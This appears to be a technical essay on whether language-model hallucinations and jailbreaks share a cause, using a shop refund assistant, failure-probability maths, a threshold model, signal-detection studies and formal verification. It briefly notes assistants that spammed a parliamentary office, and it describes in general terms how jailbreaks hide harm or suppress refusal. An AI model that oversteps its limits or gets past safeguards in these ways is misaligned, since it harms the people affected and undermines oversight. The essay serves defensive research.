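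A classifier's error rate can be measured, but there is no guarantee that it will catch everything, and determined people can search for what it misses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company tests the classifiers that guard against requests about chemical and biological weapons. The company pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find, and it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many weaknesses as all those outsiders together. It marked that goal complete in October 2026. Such testing helps the company find and fix weaknesses, but it can't prove that none are left.

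Narrow permissions offer a much firmer guarantee, because they don't depend on what the model writes. The shop's payment software could accept only the logged-in customer's orders, check the delivery date itself, pay no more than the purchase price, and refund each order only once, to the original card. A customer might still persuade the assistant to promise £5,000, but the software wouldn't pay it. If the shop has 1,000 eligible orders worth at most £50 each, the assistant can't pay out more than £50,000, however badly it fails. In control theory terms, the software removes disallowed payments from the reachable set without changing the model.

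Permissions are the clearest case of one safeguard for both problems, because the same limits work whether a model makes a mistake or is jailbroken. They would also have helped with the assistants that pursued a £350 train refund, since one without permission to send emails couldn't have spammed a parliamentary office. But permissions don't restrict what a model says, so a limit on payments would not have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from misdescribing the airline's refund policy.

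Finally, the shop can require a person to approve unusual refunds, such as late claims for damaged goods. This can stop either kind of failure if the person checks the original order and messages. If they see only the assistant's summary, a false summary may mislead them. The software can guarantee that no unusual refund goes out without approval, but not that the approval is correct. Someone who approves hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them closely.

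### One failure in 10,000

Suppose that after all this, the assistant gives a forbidden or false reply once in 10,000 tries. If each try fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

At an error rate of one in 10,000, a shop whose 10,000 customers each ask one question should expect about one wrong answer, which it can often put right with an apology and a refund. At the same rate, an attacker who uses a program to send 10,000 messages cheaply has a 63% chance of at least one success. The attacker needs only one failure and can aim for the kind worth the most money. How much this matters depends on what the product is permitted to do. A single £40 refund isn't worth much effort to an attacker, but unlimited gift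 vouchers would be.

The same formula shows how hard it is to test for rare failures. A shop that tries 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of seeing no failure at all. Cheng and colleagues give a rule for how many samples a tester needs to see every kind of output that has a probability of at least *p*. With *N* kinds of output and a confidence of 1 − δ, the number is at least

ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

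and never less than *N*. For two kinds of output, safe and unsafe, a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, the shop needs about 36,900 samples. They must also resemble the messages it will receive, which it can't ensure when an attacker writes them.

Real attempts often aren't independent. If the software always picks the most likely token, sending the same message in a new conversation each time normally gives the same reply. If one message in 10,000 always works and the others never do, picking one at random and sending it 10,000 times still has only a 0.01% chance of success. An attacker who tries all 10,000 messages is certain to succeed.

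Failures can also cluster by subject. Suppose half of all forbidden requests never succeed and the other half succeed an average of twice in 10,000 tries. The overall average is still 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who tries one randomly chosen request 10,000 times has a 43% chance of success, compared with 63% if every request succeeded at the average rate. Ordinary errors can cluster too. A policy page that has just gone out of date can cause hundreds of wrong answers in a day, having caused none the day before.

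Attackers who learn from each refusal or copy a method that has already worked can do better than 63%. The shop can make this harder by limiting messages or closing accounts after suspicious attempts, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

Safeguards also work better together when their mistakes are unrelated. If the model complies with one attack in 100 and a classifier independently misses one in 100, together they let through one in 10,000. But an attack written in code may get past both, because neither recognises what it means. If the classifier misses half of the attacks that fool the model, one in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many. A spending limit in ordinary payment software doesn't have this weakness, because the customer's wording doesn't affect it.

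## What would a shared account have to explain?

A spending limit stops a bad payment whether an AI assistant made a mistake or somebody tricked it. A company can therefore limit the harm from both kinds of failure without knowing whether they share a cause. Reducing both by changing the model, however, requires an account of what goes wrong in each case.

### Requirements

A shared account needs a quantity that researchers can measure without using hallucination or jailbreak scores. If they define over-compliance as a model answering when it shouldn't, for example, many false answers and all jailbreaks count as over-compliance by definition, so finding it in both is not evidence that they share a cause.

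*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) argues that combining the partial knowledge of a model's components can produce more confidence than the components justify. It derives versions of this result mathematically for an idealised auction, for probability forecasts and for the design that most language models use. But Karpowicz doesn't treat the three cases as one mechanism, because that would require a single quantity defined independently of any one setting.

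Such a quantity is possible for some decisions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a particular tool would be wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. The room has a state *v*, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by *m*. The evidence for using the tool is

evidence = |v| − |v + m|

If a very dry room has a state of −2 and a humidifier adds 2, the room's distance from 0 falls from 2 to 0, so the evidence is 2 − 0, or +2. In a dangerously wet room with a state of +3, the same humidifier increases the distance from 3 to 5, so the evidence is 3 − 5, or −2. A rule computes the evidence, so it doesn't depend on how any model answers. Ignorance and harm have no common scale like this one, although the number of times a fact appears in the training text would be a start for measuring ignorance.

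The account also has to predict failures. A theory that fits only successful refusals, like those Son and colleagues kept for their analysis, could describe refusal correctly without explaining why models sometimes fail to refuse.

A shared account must allow for attackers who search for prompts that make a model fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got past ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A useful account would predict which changes in wording help an attacker and whether the same changes also produce false answers.

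Some factual errors don't result from a failure to refuse. A model that has learned a wrong date has no sign that it should withhold that date, and a model that miscounts the letters in a word isn't doing so to please the user. An account based on refusal covers only part of the correctness problem unless it can explain these errors another way.

Finally, the account should predict when a repair for one failure will help or harm the other, since the published experiments conflict. The effect probably depends on how the model behaved before the repair. On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini were almost equally accurate, at 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool while Phi called it on most examples. Making both models call the tool more often should help Gemma and hurt Phi.

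### A threshold and two detectors

A simple model shows how two failures could share one part of their cause but not another. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *U* be the strength of the signs of ignorance that a language model detects, and *H* the strength of the signs of harm, each from 0 to 1. If *p* is the probability of declining, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + 4U + 4H

The left side is the log-odds of declining. *b* is the model's general readiness to decline, so raising it lowers the threshold the two signals have to reach. With *b* at −2, an unanswerable question with a *U* of 0.4 has log-odds of −2 + 1.6, or −0.4, which is a 40% probability of declining.

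| Request | U | H | Declined, b = −2 | Declined, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0 | 0 | 12% | 27% |
| Unanswerable question | 0.4 | 0 | 40% | 65% |
| Plain harmful request | 0 | 0.9 | 83% | 93% |
| Disguised harmful request | 0 | 0.1 | 17% | 35% |

Raising *b* reduces both failures but makes the model refuse more ordinary questions. This could explain why training on one kind of refusal also increased the other in Son and colleagues' experiments. In this account, over-compliance corresponds to a low *b*. Lowering *b* to get more correct answers from a model should also make the model easier to jailbreak.

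Improving either detector reduces only one kind of failure. If the model gets better at recognising what it doesn't know, so that *U* for the unanswerable question rises from 0.4 to 0.8, it declines that question 77% of the time, but its responses to harmful requests don't change. If it instead gets better at recognising disguised harmful requests, so that *H* for the disguised request rises from 0.1 to 0.9, it refuses that request 83% of the time but invents as many answers as before.

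Raising *b* can't single out misremembered facts, because they have a *U* of about 0, just like questions that the model answers correctly.

The shared threshold also does little against a persistent attacker. With the higher *b*, a disguised request succeeds 65% of the time instead of 83%. If the attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls only from more than 99% to 96%.

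An attacker has two ways to succeed in this model. One is to hide the harm, which lowers *H*. The other is to make the model less ready to decline anything, which lowers *b*. Both can have the same attack success rate but very different effects on hallucination:

| | Harmful request declined | Unanswerable question declined |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83% | 40% |
| Attack lowers H from 0.9 to 0.4 | 40% | 40% |
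| Attack lowers b from −2 to −4 | 40% | 8% |

Real jailbreaks also seem to work in more than one way. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal signal while its activations still represent the request as harmful. It also found that jailbreaks that use persuasion sometimes change the model's representation of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggests that some attacks exploit this divergence.

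But an attack could suppress a safety refusal without lowering *b*, by weakening the connection between harm and refusal, which would reduce the 4 in front of *H*. The model would then still detect the harm but answer anyway, and its responses to questions it can't answer wouldn't change. Measuring only harmful requests can't distinguish this from a lower *b*.

### Does a model have one threshold?

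Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate an observer's ability to tell two things apart from the observer's readiness to report one of them. Applied to safety refusals, the two measures are

sensitivity d′ = z(harmful requests refused) − z(harmless requests refused)

criterion c = −½ × [z(harmful requests refused) + z(harmless requests refused)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A model that refuses 50% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones also has a sensitivity of 2, but its criterion is 1. It distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones equally well but refuses less readily.

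In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the prompt prioritized refusing unsafe requests. Making the instructions more explicit and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while sensitivity barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Those averages correspond to an increase in refusals from about 75% to 80% of harmful requests, and from 4.6% to 5.8% of harmless ones.

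Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three leading commercial models on only 28–30 requests each, so the evidence about them is thin. They also didn't test whether the same prompts changed how often models declined questions they couldn't answer. Their results support the idea that the threshold for refusing harmful requests can move, but not that the same threshold governs declining unanswerable questions.

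Other studies suggest that *b* isn't a fixed property of a model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether AI had written a text. Telling them that 80% of the texts came from AI, instead of 20%, moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14. The paper concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and prompt together. If the same is true of declining, both the operator and the user can change *b* through the prompt.

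However, raising a model's temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, can change both the criterion and sensitivity. Cacioli (2026) found this in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which tested three models on facts in 168,000 trials. Both measures change because temperature affects the answers themselves as well as the model's confidence in them.

Dong and colleagues' results are the most informative about whether a threshold carries over between tasks. A model's criterion on their questions about tools didn't consistently predict its criterion on four other tests of when to act, and on one of them the correlation was −0.01. The researchers then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been steered towards acting. This moved the criterion towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and outside test that they scored, while sensitivity stayed about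 the same.

So a change to the threshold can carry over to other tasks even when the original threshold doesn't. If declining to answer works the same way, hallucination and jailbreak rates could be uncorrelated across models even though one intervention changes both. But these tests covered decisions about whether to act, such as whether to call a tool, and none compared declining out of ignorance with declining to avoid harm.

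The results also fit the requirement about repairs. Making models readier to act generally improved accuracy, by up to six points, where they had been too reluctant. Where they had been too ready, accuracy mostly stayed about the same or fell by up to four points, but in one case fell by about ten.

### Frameworks that cover both problems

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models declining to answer, puts both problems in one framework. Each request is scored from 0 to 1 on whether the question is answerable, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether the request and answer fit human values. The system declines completely if any score is 0 and answers fully if all three are 1. Otherwise, the designer chooses a rule for combining the scores.

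Whether the scores are averaged or the lowest is used can decide the outcome. Suppose the scores are 0.9 for answerability, 0.3 for confidence and 1 for values. The degree of refusal is 0.27 if it is one minus the average score, but 0.7 if it is one minus the lowest. The framework describes how a system should decide, so it isn't evidence of how real models combine the scores. When Itai and colleagues looked for the framework's three grounds for declining inside Qwen3-4B, they found only small overlaps. The direction for ambiguous questions had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the direction for missing knowledge and 0.09 with the direction for harm.

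One of the survey's measures shows how a common framework can blur the problems. It defines the attack success rate as one minus the share of cases in which a model correctly declines, but its formula counts wrong answers to answerable questions among the cases the model should have declined:

attack success = 1 − correctly declined / (correctly declined + wrongly answered + answerable questions answered incorrectly)

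"Wrongly answered" here means the model answered something it should have declined. Suppose a model refuses 45 of 50 harmful requests and also gets 30 ordinary questions wrong. It complied with 10% of the harmful requests, but the formula gives 1 − 45/80, or 44%, if the 30 wrong answers are also counted, so factual errors would make the model appear easier to jailbreak than it is.

The survey also reports a disagreement about whether declining is a general skill. One group of researchers argued that a model trained to decline on some tasks can apply that skill to others, while another found that the training carried over poorly between subjects. If the first group is right, a shared threshold is more plausible.

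*Selective prediction* is a simpler framework, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Researchers describe the result with two numbers:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions it is asked and gets 20 wrong, for a risk of 20%. If it answers only the 50 it is most confident about and gets five wrong, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 10%. A risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage. If the five remaining errors are misremembered facts, a stricter confidence threshold may leave the risk at about 10%.

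The same curve could describe safety if a harm score replaced confidence and the risk were the share of answered requests that are harmful. But the curve gives an average over a fixed set of requests, not the worst case.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stricter approach that also covers an adversary who searches for inputs that make the system fail. Their *guaranteed safe* designs combine a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some limit.

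For the online shop's refund assistant, the world model could cover orders, delivery dates and the payment software. The specification might be that no refund exceeds the purchase price. A proof that the software enforces this limit would hold for every message a customer could write, including messages nobody has tested.

The guarantee depends on the world model being right. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, so a proven specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, that lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps.

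Guarantees are much harder to obtain for a language model itself. *BEAVER* (2025) explains that verifying a model means accounting for every possible output, including very unlikely ones, which researchers generally consider infeasible for models this large. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) derives formal bounds on the probability of harmful output, but only for one fixed prompt, so they don't cover the other prompts an attacker might try.

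*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal methods to classifiers that screen for harmful content and found gaps in every one it tested. But it searched the classifiers' internal numerical representations of text, so some gaps may not correspond to any message a user can type.

### Specifying facts and rules

A guarantee against both failures would need a precise definition of a true answer and of a permitted one. Neither is always easier to write than the other:

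| | Easier to specify | Harder to specify |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | An order's refund deadline, calculated from its delivery date | Whether a summary of a legal dispute is accurate |
| **Usage rules** | Never refund more than the purchase price | Never give harmful advice |

Dalrymple and colleagues explain why the rule against harmful advice is hard to formalise. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues note similar problems with a rule that a system must never lie.

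*Containment Verification* (2026) draws the boundary in nearly the same place. Its method can verify rules about actions in a defined format, such as a payment with an amount and a recipient. It can't verify that a model's words are truthful or free of manipulation, because that requires interpreting them. Difficult facts and difficult usage rules are therefore both outside its scope.

Even a clear rule has to keep its meaning when it is translated into formal language. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of research on AI agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. They found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's plan for a whole task.

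An operator can make a usage rule easier to check by changing the rule, which it can't do with a fact. For example, an operator that can't define harmful medical advice can forbid all medical advice, though users then lose some useful answers.

It can, however, limit what its assistant may claim. If every statement about refunds must have support in the current policy, an unsupported statement becomes a breach of product bounds, and one check covers some failures of both kinds. Karpowicz proves that a program can carry out such a check under certain conditions. But a supported answer can still be false if the policy page is outdated, and a correct answer may have no support in the documents.

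### How the candidate accounts compare

The table sets the main proposals against the requirements.

| Account | Independent quantity | Predicts failures | Searching adversary | Errors with no decision to decline | Effects of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General arguments and proofs | No | That some exist, but not which | Only for failures of the same type | Yes | No |
| Son and colleagues' shared route to refusal | Partly, a direction found from both kinds of refusal | Not tested | No | No | Partly |
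| Gao and colleagues' over-compliance | Partly, neurons chosen using factual errors | Yes, for false answers | Fixed jailbreak prompts only | No | Conflicting evidence |
| Jin and colleagues' attention theory | No, it has no measure of truth | Not shown | Yes | Unclear | Only that repairs help both |
| Johnson and Huo's tipping formula | No, the user defines bad output | In small models | No | In principle | No |
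| Threshold and two detectors | Not yet | Once someone measures U and H | Yes | No | Yes |

The threshold model does well here partly because nobody has tested it. *U* and *H* are free to vary, so it could fit almost any result afterwards. To make it a real theory, researchers would have to fix both values before seeing how the language model behaves. It also leaves out misremembered facts, which would still need an explanation based on training data or memory.

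### Experiments that would separate them

One experiment could test whether ignorance and harm share a threshold. Researchers would choose an open model with public training text and ask it about people who appear in that text zero, one, ten or a hundred times. This varies the model's ignorance without relying on its answers. To vary harm, they could use the 300 requests in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which cover ten topics at five levels of harm.

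They would then change the system prompt, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, and estimate *b* for each kind of request. If there is one threshold, both estimates should move by about the same amount. In the illustration, refusals of unanswerable questions would rise from 40% to 65%, and refusals of plain harmful requests from 83% to 93%. About 60 unanswerable questions and 160 harmful requests under each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting changes of that size.

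The same experiment could include requests that are both unanswerable and mildly harmful. With *U* and *H* both at 0.4, the shared model declines 77% of the time, because it adds the two signals before applying the threshold. Two entirely separate routes that each declined 40% of the time would together decline 64% of the time.

In a different experiment, researchers would apply the wording of several jailbreaks with similar success rates to harmless questions about invented people and books. An attack that lowers *b* should make the model invent more answers, while one that hides harm, or weakens only the connection between harm and refusal, should not. Probes for harm could help tell the last two kinds of attack apart.

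This test needs answerable questions as a control, because some jailbreaks make a model less accurate by garbling the question. Researchers would have to count refusals, invented answers and irrelevant replies separately. If every successful jailbreak also made the model invent more answers, that would be strong evidence for a shared threshold. If none did, those jailbreaks are very unlikely to work by lowering a shared threshold.

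Neither experiment includes forbidden output that nobody provoked. A test version of the shop's assistant, with simulated payments, could fill all four cells of the original comparison:

| | Nobody provokes it | Someone searches for a way to provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| **False output** | Customers ask about warranties, including some that the documents don't cover | A program searches for wording that makes the assistant state a wrong warranty period |
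| **Forbidden output** | Customers with late refund claims ask for help, but not for an exception | A program searches for wording that makes the assistant issue a late refund |

The false and forbidden outputs should concern different subjects, because on the same subject one mistaken belief could trivially cause both. For example, an assistant that wrongly believed the refund deadline was 60 days would misstate the deadline and issue forbidden refunds. The searches for false and forbidden outputs should also have the same number of attempts, so that extra attempts don't explain any difference in their results.

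The researchers would then apply one repair at a time and see which cells change. Adding better documents should mostly affect false output. If the trigger matters more than the content, training the assistant to resist manipulative wording should reduce both kinds of provoked failure but not the unprovoked ones. If a shared threshold matters most, telling the assistant to decline when in doubt should reduce all four kinds of failure and also make it refuse more customer questions that it could have answered.
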